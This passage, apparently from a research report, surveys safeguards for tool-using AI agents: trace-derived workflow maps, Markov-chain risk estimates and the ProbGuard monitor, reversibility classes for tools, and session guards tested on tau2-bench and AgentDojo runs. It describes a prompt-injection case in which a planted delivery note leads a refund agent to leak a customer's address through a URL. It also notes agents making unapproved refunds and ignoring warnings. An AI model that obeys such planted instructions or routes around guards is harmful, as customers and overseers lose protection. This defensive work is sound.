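Tests guided by the graph reached an average of 39 to 46 different boundaries per agent, 0.6 to 9.6 more than tests a model wrote from the conversations alone. The smaller gains could be due to chance. The graph's effect on the number of faults found is less clear. Adding up the researchers' averages gives 43 runs with confirmed faults when the targets came from the graph, 39 when the program picked random moments in the conversations, and 32 when the model had only the conversations.

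The researchers also planted faults to test AgentEval, which caught 28 of 32 altered rules on average, but only 17 of 29 faulty tools. Some faulty tools went unnoticed because the agent still reached the right answer. Others can't show up in a conversation, such as a tool that sends $3,000 when the agent reports a refund of $300.

### Which steps depend on which

A directly-follows graph records the sequence of steps, but one step can follow another without depending on it. For example, the agent might look up an order and then the delivery rules, when it could just as well have looked up the rules first.

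*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) draws a different kind of map, which connects each tool call to the earlier results it used. The program first looks for exact matches, such as a file name that one call returned and a later call included. A language model can then suggest less obvious links, which the program marks as suggestions. The program can also combine the maps from several runs and show how many runs support each link. Rare branches stay visible, so an unapproved refund that occurred in only one run would still appear. The work is preliminary, and the researchers have labelled only ten traces by hand to check the links against.

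El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, measured how often the order of calls gives the wrong dependencies, using 3,350 synthetic conversations about travel in which the true dependencies were known. When they assumed that each call depended on the one just before it, only 58% of the resulting links were real. Their own rule links two calls only if the later one uses a value the earlier one produced. A simple automatic version of this rule was right 93% of the time and found 94% of the real links. Most of its accuracy came from assuming that each value came from the latest call that could have produced it.

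A map of data dependencies would miss the most important rule in the refund agent's workflow, that approval must come before payment. The order number and amount in issue_refund both come from read_order. The manager's approval supplies neither, so the map would have no arrow from approval to payment. The shop could fix this by having request_approval return a number that issue_refund must include. The map would then include the arrow, and a guard could check that the approval was for the right order and amount.

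El Yadouni and Li use these links to turn recorded runs into a mostly fixed workflow, so the model no longer has to choose every step. In one example, an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo in three runs, using 34 calls in total. Many of these calls only read instructions or repeated earlier attempts. The finished workflow needed 11 calls.

To test the workflow on new cases, the researchers built it from two of the three runs each time and tried it on the remaining one. It passed every check in two of the three cases. In the other case, the recipient wasn't in the Venmo friend list, and neither of the runs used to build the workflow had shown what to do. The workflow stopped without requesting any money. That is a good way to fail, but the test covered only one task, and the researchers used some handwritten code to carry out the workflow.

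In a second example, an agent had used songs from a to-do list to change a playlist. The recorded calls didn't show whether it had added or removed the songs, so TraceCompiler refused to produce a workflow. El Yadouni and Li tried only these two of 56 tasks and don't report how often it would refuse on the others. A shop would want to know that before relying on the tool, because if it refused most tasks, the agent would still choose its own steps much as before.

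## Estimating the chance that a run reaches a dangerous state

Some runs will go wrong as long as the agent chooses its own steps. A map recovered from traces can show that the agent sometimes pays without approval, and a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table can list the same problem, but neither shows how likely a run is to end that way or which route the shop should guard first. The shop can work out both by assigning a probability to each transition.

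Estimating probabilities can also allow earlier warnings. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025; revised 2026), which describes a monitoring program, gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Partway through cooking, the agent gets a second task, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. A rule that reacts only to the violation would not trigger until the ten minutes had passed, when the pot may already have boiled dry. A monitor with an estimate of how often the agent comes back late could warn it as it left.

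The refund agent needs such warnings less, because a guard on issue_refund can block a payment before any money moves. Prediction is more useful when harm builds up over several individually allowed steps, such as cancelling an order and deleting the customer's account on the same afternoon.

### Markov chains and absorbing states

A discrete-time Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. "Discrete-time" means that it counts steps instead of minutes. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves, so each way a run can end is an absorbing state.

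The chain relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the next state depends only on the current one and not on how the run got there:

P(next state | current state and all earlier states) = P(next state | current state)

The shop can estimate the probabilities by counting transitions in its recorded runs, or by restarting runs from a saved step. If the agent left the "checking" state 1,000 times and went straight to an unapproved refund 20 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.02.

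### Which transition to guard first

Suppose the shop has counted its transitions and found these probabilities, which are invented:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Awaiting approval | 0.90 |
| Checking | Refunded without approval | 0.02 |
| Checking | Closed | 0.08 |
| Awaiting approval | Refunded properly | 0.85 |
| Awaiting approval | Checking | 0.10 |
| Awaiting approval | Refunded without approval | 0.05 |

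Let c be the chance that a run now in "checking" ends in an unapproved refund, and a the same chance from "awaiting approval". From "checking", the agent can make the unapproved payment at once, or move on to "awaiting approval" and face the risk there. From "awaiting approval", it can make the payment or go back to "checking". This gives two equations:

c = 0.02 + 0.90a

a = 0.05 + 0.10c

Substituting the second into the first gives c = 0.065 + 0.09c, so c = 0.065/0.91, or 7.1%. Then a is 5.7%. A shop with 200 refund requests a day would make about 14 unapproved refunds.

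If the shop can guard only one of the two dangerous transitions, it should guard the later one. Those runs would then end in "refunded properly", which removes the 0.05 from the second equation and lowers the total to 2.2%. If it guards the earlier one instead, those runs end in "closed", which removes the 0.02 from the first equation and lowers the total only to 4.9%.

The difference depends on both the probabilities and how often a run visits each state. On average, a run visits "checking" 1.10 times and "awaiting approval" 0.99 times. Multiplying visits by risk gives 1.10 × 0.02 = 2.2% for the earlier transition and 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.9% for the later one, which add up to the original 7.1%. In a longer task, a rare mistake at a step the agent repeats 50 times could add more risk than a common mistake at a step it seldom reaches.

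For larger chains, a computer does the same calculation with matrices. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between states that aren't absorbing, the expected number of visits to each state is:

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this formula to agent traces to estimate how likely a run is to succeed and how much changing one transition would affect the result. It recommends using such estimates to choose which changes to test. Testing makes sense here too, since an agent whose payment is blocked might try another route instead of closing the case.

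The estimates are also uncertain when data is scarce. Suppose the 0.05 came from five unapproved refunds in 100 visits to "awaiting approval". The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. If the true figure were 2%, the two transitions would contribute about equally, and the shop would have no strong reason to guard the later one first.

One guard on issue_refund could cover both routes. The comparison is more useful when each guard uses resources, such as a manager's time.

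### How ProbGuard predicts a violation

ProbGuard starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the current situation that software can answer. For the household agent, experts might ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns any situation into a string of bits called a bit vector. For example, 100 means that the stove is on and the agent has been away for less than ten minutes, while 101 means that it has been away for at least ten, which is the hazard. This technique, called predicate abstraction, uses the three predicates to reduce the many possible arrangements of a kitchen to at most eight states.

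The experts also rule out transitions that can't happen. In a driving task, a car that has crashed can't go on to reach its destination, so a collision is an absorbing state. For the refund agent, they could rule out any transition from "refund paid" back to "refund not paid".

The program then counts transitions in recorded runs. A transition that never appears in a small sample may still be possible, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every permitted transition, which is called smoothing:

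P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times the agent went from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of times it left state i, and kᵢ is the number of permitted transitions from i. Suppose the refund agent left "checking" 100 times without making an unapproved payment. With three permitted transitions, the smoothed estimate of that payment's probability is 1/103, or about 1%.

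This is safer than Cho and colleagues' filter, which would remove a transition seen only once. But the 1% comes from the sample size, so the shop can learn little about the agent from it. With 30 visits, the estimate would have been 3%. If the agent makes this payment once in 10,000 visits on average, the 1% estimate is about 100 times too high.

Wang and Wei also calculate how many runs are needed for a 95% chance that the predicted probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The household agent needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the chain. For driving, smoothing would require an impractical number of runs, because the car stays in the same state from one moment to the next more than 99.9% of the time. Using plain counts instead reduces this to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but gives a weaker guarantee.

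Their experiments used only 30 runs for each task or driving scenario, so the guarantees don't apply to the results. Even an estimate that met the standard would be too rough for the refund agent, because an error of 10 percentage points is larger than the agent's 7.1% risk.

While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies the current state and looks up the predicted probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If this probability is below a threshold, θ, ProbGuard can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the model's prompt. In one kitchen example, the predicted probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the model receives a warning and can turn off the stove before leaving. With a higher threshold, ProbGuard intervenes at lower levels of risk.

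A threshold is useful only if the states separate risky runs from safe ones. In the refund chain, the chance of staying safe is 92.9% from "checking" and 94.3% from "awaiting approval". The monitor would never warn before an unapproved refund with θ at 0.90, and would warn in every run with θ at 0.95. The shop would need a more informative predicate, such as whether the customer claims that a manager has already approved the refund.

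### Tests on driving and household tasks

The first test used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and handwritten rules, with no language model. Wang and Wei ran it in a simulator on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, such as failing to stop at a red light. They measured how long before the violation ProbGuard gave its first warning. They also ran safe drives in six scenarios to count false alarms.

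With θ at 0.3, the monitor warns only when it predicts a violation with more than 70% probability. It warned before all seven violations and raised no false alarms. Four warnings came between six and 15.84 seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead. One of those came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which was of no practical use because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to calculate a prediction.

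Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds ahead at θ = 0.7, but also more false alarms. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

The comparison with REDriver, an earlier monitor for self-driving cars, is inconclusive. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Wang and Wei report ProbGuard's false alarms but not REDriver's, so we can't tell which monitor offers the better trade-off between early warnings and false alarms.

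The agent in the second test was more like those in this report, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose its actions. It carried out simulated household tasks from a safety benchmark. When the predicted risk was too high, ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response to predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
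| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings did better on both measures than halting at θ = 0.5.

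About one run in seven was still unsafe with warnings, because the model can ignore a warning but not a guard. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model might respond to warnings differently.

### Experts have to choose the predicates

The choice of predicates limits what ProbGuard can detect, as with any list of states. Without a predicate for the agent's location, the chain couldn't distinguish an agent cooking at the stove from one that has left the stove unattended.

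Cho and colleagues tested ProbGuard without expert predicates. They rebuilt it for five datasets of coding and customer-service runs, using the agent's latest activity as the state, and kept the best score from 20 configurations on each dataset. ProbGuard predicted failed runs with an average AUROC of 0.641, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method averaged 0.817 and scored higher than ProbGuard on all five datasets.

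The comparison shows that ProbGuard depends heavily on its predicates, but not that Cho and colleagues' map is better. They partly attribute ProbGuard's lower score to having too few visits to each state. But their machines also have one state per activity, so this can't explain much of the gap. Their predictor probably did better because it also used details such as the number of errors at each state. ProbGuard is also meant to predict harm, not failed tasks. The two methods can be combined by running ProbGuard's calculation on a map recovered from traces.

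Software can also choose predicates from recorded runs, as the prototype *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) does. A developer still selects which variables to record, such as whether the tests have passed. The program then looks for the question whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool call, splits the runs by that answer, and repeats this within each group.

This could miss the predicate that matters most for the refund agent. If the agent is equally likely to call issue_refund with or without the manager's approval, knowing about the approval doesn't help predict the next call. The program would then have no basis for separating approved refunds from unapproved ones, so the map would be less likely to show approvals the more often the agent ignored them.

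The researchers tested the prototype on a simple program that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected unusual run lengths and unusual proportions of reading and writing, but the check on proportions produced many false alarms. The prototype doesn't yet refine its model, but the researchers plan to have it add a predicate whenever the model predicts a violation by a route that the recorded runs don't support. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) describes an earlier version of this idea.

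### An agent can remember more than its current state

A language model's next call can depend on everything in its prompt, which may include a refusal from 20 steps earlier. This conflicts with the Markov assumption unless the state records every part of the history that affects the next call.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors earlier in a conversation affect a model's later accuracy. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the task at that turn was the same. The effect was largely absent in models that reason before answering, so it may matter less for current agents. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that the latest turn of a conversation influences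 the next one most, but earlier turns also have some influence. A chain that uses only the current state may therefore be a reasonable approximation.

The amount of work an agent has left can also affect its accuracy. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the bigger task's prompt. An agent might therefore be more likely to make a mistake on the first item when a customer reports ten damaged items instead of one, and a chain built from single-item requests wouldn't predict that increase.

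Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes it difficult to tell whether an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple chain in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with time measured by how long a human would need. In 2026, he concluded that the chance probably falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the success rates behind this conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern.

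Suppose half of the shop's requests carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 9%, for an average of 5%. After 20 steps, most of the difficult runs have failed, so the average risk per step among the remaining runs is about 2%, even though neither kind of request has become safer. A chain that pools them would underestimate the risk of the difficult requests and overestimate that of the easy ones.

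Analysts can test for some of these problems. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the ordinary chain with one that also uses the previous state, and rejects the ordinary chain if the extra history improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The test rejected the ordinary chain for all 15 sets of synthetic runs that had a two-step memory, while a check based only on how long successful runs took rejected it for none. The test uses only one extra step of history, so it could miss the effect of a much earlier refusal. The paper's main tests also used synthetic runs, so they don't show whether real agents would pass.

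When a chain fails the test, the usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. The shop could add a predicate for whether a manager has already refused the refund. But each new predicate leaves fewer recorded visits to each state.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) searches for the relevant history automatically. A language model groups the agent's actions and their results under shared labels, and a learning algorithm merges two points in the recorded runs only if similar things happen after them. Reading an order before approval and reading it afterwards could remain separate states, whereas Cho and colleagues would merge them. But if the agent pays equally often in both situations, this algorithm may merge them too.

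### When the model or prompt changes

ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them during use, so changing the model, the prompt or a tool can make them wrong. Koohestani and colleagues add that handwritten predicates may also need to change with the agent.

The maps that Cho and colleagues recovered stayed largely the same when the model changed, but the transition probabilities may differ. If a new model made an unapproved payment from "checking" 4% of the time instead of 2%, the shop's total risk would rise from 7.1% to about 9%, with no new arrow on the map.

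The shop would need roughly 500 visits to "checking" to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. With 200 requests a day, this would take more than two days, and the agent would make over 40 unapproved refunds in the meantime. It would be safer to run old requests through the new model with simulated tools and recalculate the probabilities before the model can pay anyone.

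## Rating each action by whether it can be undone

A team that estimates how likely each action is to go wrong has to redo its estimates whenever the model changes. Whether someone can recall a sent email doesn't depend on the model, so the team could rate the email tool's reversibility once and keep that rating.

Rating tools is also much less work than mapping routes. The coding agent that Cho and colleagues studied rarely took the same path twice, but it built all its paths from a short list of activities. The refund agent has six tools. If the shop rates each one by how hard a mistaken call would be to undo, ordinary software can check the rating for each call, let the harmless calls through and hold the rest for a person. The software doesn't need a record of the agent's route. This is also the method's main weakness, because some calls are harmless on one route and harmful on another.

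### Reversibility in planning and reinforcement learning

The idea comes from automated planning, the study of programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, which describes a program that blocks tool calls when it can't find a way to undo them, give the classical definition. An action a is reversible in a state s if some sequence of further actions, π, leads back to s:

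π(a(s)) = s

The definition covers only the facts the state records. The refund agent's 72 combinations include whether the customer has received an email, and no tool can change that fact back, so send_email is irreversible. If the analyst had left that fact out, send_email wouldn't change the state and would count as reversible.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, built the idea into training. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues had an agent learn how to return to its starting state while it learned its task, and kept it out of states it couldn't reliably return from. In 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed relative reachability, a penalty for actions that make other states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. For example, an agent that breaks a vase loses reward because it can never again reach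 a state in which the vase is whole.

Both methods suit an agent that can practise. A shop can't let its agent make real payments to learn which ones can't be reversed, so someone has to supply the ratings in advance.

### Four classes and a reversibility ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, rate actions in order to handle a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. They use four classes:

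| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Changes nothing in the outside world | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible (R) | A second action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable (K) | Has no exact undo, but a later action leaves an acceptable result | Sending an email and then a correction; booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee |
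| Irreversible (X) | Has no compensation, or only one that costs too much | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" usually has a wider meaning. The idempotent hint in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) marks any tool that is safe to call twice, which can include a tool that deletes a file.

The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its available tools in the first two classes:

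ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) / (number of all tools)

The refund agent has two idempotent actions, read_order and request_approval. Two more, cancel_order and delete_account, are reversible as long as staff can still restore the order or the account. The send_email action is compensable, and issue_refund is irreversible once the payment settles. Four of the six actions are therefore idempotent or reversible, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio falls to 0.5 when the parcel leaves, because nobody can then reinstate a cancelled order.

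Zhai and colleagues argue that this ratio limits how well an agent can adapt. If the user's new wishes conflict with an idempotent action, there is nothing to undo. A conflict with a reversible action takes one more step to fix, and a conflict with a compensable one always involves some loss. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. Better tools can change this, as can leaving the irreversible steps until last, but a better model doesn't.

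They also conclude that a run of n calls will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n calls that are compensable or irreversible. This doesn't follow, because the ratio is based on the number of tools, and agents call some tools more often than others. If the refund agent makes ten lookups and sends one email, the formula gives at least 3.7 such calls, but the run contains only one.

Their experiments used simulated tasks such as planning an event. The user contradicted the agent just after its first step that it couldn't exactly undo. For example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. Their method finds the earliest step that can't be exactly undone and conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for everything from there on, and keeps the earlier work. With the model DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality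 and discarded an average of 0.78 steps. Restarting the task scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.41.

Quality fell from 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. Part of that drop has another cause, since quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew about the change from the beginning. The researchers built the tools and labelled them correctly, so the experiments don't test whether anyone can rate real tools reliably.

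### Five classes and three conditions for an exact undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, attempt that for tools people already use. They define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then tell someone |
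| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person or an outside process must help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act without a person |

Their software is simpler than the policy. By default, it asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions, and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the agent's existing permissions.

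An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The principal, meaning the actor whose powers the analyst is assessing, can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change to a customer's record meets the first condition, but it is little use to an agent without permission to edit the record. The planning definition lacks the third condition. Deleting a public message restores the page, but people who read the message still know what it said.

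A tool's class can depend on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for specific harmless forms. These rules must recognise a form as safe, because a call can do harm without containing anything obviously dangerous. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. Any call the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

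An action's class describes what happens when the call works as requested. The scheme doesn't cover a payment tool that pays twice because of a fault, so the double refund still needs its own safeguard.

### Rating the refund agent's tools

Here are both sets of ratings for the refund agent, which is the principal in the third column:

| Tool | Four classes | Five classes | Reason for the five-class rating |
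|---|---|---|---|
| read_order | I | R0 | It changes nothing |
| request_approval | I | R0 | It only puts a question to a manager |
| issue_refund | X | R3 | The shop would have to ask the customer to pay the money back |
| cancel_order, before the parcel leaves | R | R3 | Staff can reinstate the order, but the agent can't |
| cancel_order, after the parcel leaves | X | R4 | Nobody can reinstate the order |
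| send_email | K | R4 | The customer may already have read it |
| delete_account | R | R3 | Staff can restore the account for 30 days |

`cancel_order` changes class when the parcel leaves, even though the call has the same tool name and order number. A rule based only on the arguments can't detect this, so the shop has to rate every cancellation as R4 or have its software check the warehouse's records before rating it. The parcel could leave between the check and the cancellation, so the software should request a hold from the warehouse before checking the records.

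The ratings also depend on what else the agent can do. If the shop gave the agent a tool for reinstating orders, a cancellation before dispatch could become R1, and the agent could cancel the order without asking. The tool would save staff more time than a faster approval form, but it wouldn't help after dispatch.

Some of these ratings are debatable. A customer may refuse to return a refund, so a stricter analyst would put issue_refund in R4. The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues consider a correction enough to remedy a mistaken email, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), which uses similar classes for agents that operate apps through the screen, treats mistaken notifications the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put anything deliberately sent to an outsider in R4. The right rating depends on what the email says. A second message can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't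 undo the disclosure of another customer's home address. A shop that gives its email tool a single rating has to assume the worse case.

### Sagas and compensation

The compensable class comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long job split into smaller steps, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each with its own compensating action, C₁, C₂, C₃. If the third step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

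T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order that hasn't shipped. The agent cancels the order, refunds the money and emails the customer. The compensations are to reinstate the order, ask for the money back and send a correction. If the payment company rejects the refund, only the cancellation has gone through, so the software reinstates the order and the customer never gets an email about a refund that didn't happen. If the agent discovers after sending the email that it cancelled the wrong order, the software has to run all three compensations, beginning with the correction.

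Compensations can fail too. The customer might keep the money, or someone else might have bought the last item in stock. Even if all three work, the customer has received two contradictory emails. The email should therefore come last, because it is the hardest step to take back.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to language models. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system writes the compensating actions when it sets up the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. The model may get a compensating action wrong, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the action is needed, so a shop should try each one on test orders first.

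People also need to know which effects a rollback didn't reverse. The system in *Task-State Governance* shows the user which steps it can restore before it starts, and marks the effects it can't compensate for. Without that list, a manager who clicks "undo" could wrongly believe that the agent had recalled the emails.

### Ratings for 536 real tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using AI to help draft and check the ratings. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools. He rated 148 and withheld ratings for two Stripe payment tools because he had too little evidence about how they work.

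| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

The reviewer matched the registry on 75 of 148 tools, or 50.7%. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because neither set of ratings can be treated as the correct answers. The review also wasn't independent, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI rated a browser search tool as R0 and missed its option to write the results to a file.

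The sample also overrepresents difficult cases. It includes every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which make up most of the registry. Weighting the matches by each class's share of the registry raises agreement to about 74%.

The two sets of ratings mostly agree on which tools change nothing and which do something permanent, but disagree about those in between. The reviewer chose the higher class in 67 of the 73 mismatches, including for 30 of the 31 R1 tools. The disagreement over R1 matters because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery.

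Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks on the rules that lower a tool's class, and all of them passed. They had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

### MCP's own hints

A shop that doesn't want to rate its tools by hand could use the hints that come with them. Waghmare and Sufi convert the hints into their classes in four steps:

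1. A read-only tool is R0.
2. Any other tool that reaches outside parties is R4.
3. Of the rest, a tool that makes no destructive changes is R1.
4. A tool that can make destructive changes is R3.

They found comparable hints for 481 of their 536 tools. For 118 of those 481, or 24.5%, the class based on the hints differed from the registry's rating. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. At the threshold where the software starts asking for approval, 41 tools would have caused requests that are unnecessary under the registry's ratings, and 20 would have run without a request that those ratings require. Ten of those 20 had hints marking them as read-only, although the registry rates them R4. The registry's ratings are drafts, so some of these differences could be mistakes in the registry.

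Other differences come from the hints themselves. No combination of hints leads to R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were bound to differ. A server also sets a tool's hints when it describes the tool, so cancel_order would carry the same hints before and after the parcel leaves.

Many tools have no hints to convert. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 servers at random and tried to start each one. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that worked, 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. On every server with tools, either all of them had hints or none did. Under MCP's cautious defaults, the conversion above would put every tool without hints in R4, so the agent would have to ask before using one even to look up an order.

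In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that can permanently delete data, send messages, move money or run any command. They estimate that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive hint, which labels the tool as destructive, nor a confirmation step on the server, though the uncertainty is wide, from 43% to 88%. Another 20% have only the hint. They also read the code of 41 open-source programs that connect agents to such tools. In 39 of them, the hint made no difference, because the program either asked for confirmation regardless of the hint or didn't ask at all. A shop that labels its tools carefully therefore also has to check that its agent's software acts on the labels.

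### Testing whether an undo works

A rating of R1 is a prediction that someone can test by making a change, undoing it and comparing the result with the original. Waghmare and Sufi did this for text files, the version-control program Git, the database program SQLite and three web browsers. When nothing else had happened in the meantime, most of the undo procedures worked. They often failed when someone else had done some work after the agent:

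| Agent's action | What happened next | How the researchers undid it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | A colleague edits another paragraph | Put back the saved copy | The colleague's edit is lost |
| Saves a set of changes (a commit) in Git | A colleague adds another commit | Step back one commit | The colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays |
| Creates a database table | Someone adds a row to it | Delete the table | The row is lost |

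In the last case, the database ended up exactly as it was before the agent acted. This is a perfect undo by the planning definition, but it destroyed someone's work. The shop would have the same problem if it restored an order record from Monday's copy and lost a note that a staff member added on Tuesday.

The researchers tried two safer ways to undo the agent's file edits. The first restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since, and otherwise left the decision to a person. The second merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. Neither method lost any work in these tests. For the database, the researchers wrote a reverse update that applied only if the row still held the agent's value, which also protected later changes.

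The tests exposed a mistake in the registry, which rates Git's commit tool as R1 because the soft reset command undoes a commit. If the agent commits in the middle of merging two versions of a project, a soft reset brings back the files but loses Git's record that a merge was in progress. The R1 rating should apply only when no merge is in progress, but nobody had written down that condition.

The browser tests show that whether closing a tab can be undone can depend on details the agent never sees. The researchers typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored a draft in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost a draft in a formatted text editor. If the page saved each keystroke on the computer, the whole draft survived in all three browsers. No single class fits "close tab", so a cautious rating would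 have to assume that the draft will be lost, as it was in the formatted editor.

These were small, deliberately chosen tests, mostly with two sample texts per case, so they don't show how often an undo fails in general. The later edits also started only after the agent's edits were finished. Two people changing a file at the same moment would be harder to handle.

### Harmless calls that combine into a harmful one

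Suppose the shop adds a tool for opening web pages so that the agent can look at a courier's tracking page. The tool is R0, like read_order, because opening a page changes nothing. But a URL can carry data. An attacker could place a cheap order with a delivery note telling the agent to look up another customer and open a page on the attacker's site, with that customer's home address at the end of the URL. The attacker's server would record the home address, so two R0 calls would have caused a disclosure that nobody can undo.

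Access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out together made this possible. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Model Context Protocol concludes from it that risk depends on the whole session rather than any one tool, especially since people often combine tools from several servers. For example, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can call.

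The usual response is for software to track the session. After the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. The shop would put the courier's site on the list, and the agent would have to ask before opening any other page.

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar proposal by Tim Kellogg. A developer labels a tool red if it can expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it does something critical, and the agent avoids mixing the two. This would be too strict for the refund agent, because every refund needs both a red tool (read_order, which returns the customer's own words) and a blue one (issue_refund). The shop could instead require approval when the two are combined, as it already does for refunds above $200.

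Both schemes focus on untrusted text and on data leaving the system, so they could miss other combinations, such as cancelling an order and deleting the account that placed it before the shop's nightly job runs.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the session guard on recorded runs from tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks that Cho and colleagues also used, and AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. All 2,158 runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Without running any agents, they counted where each policy would have required approval in the recorded calls.

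Of the runs, 1,209 had no attack and the other 949 contained hidden instructions. The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of them.

| Policy | Attack calls it would have paused | Approval requests in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
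| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
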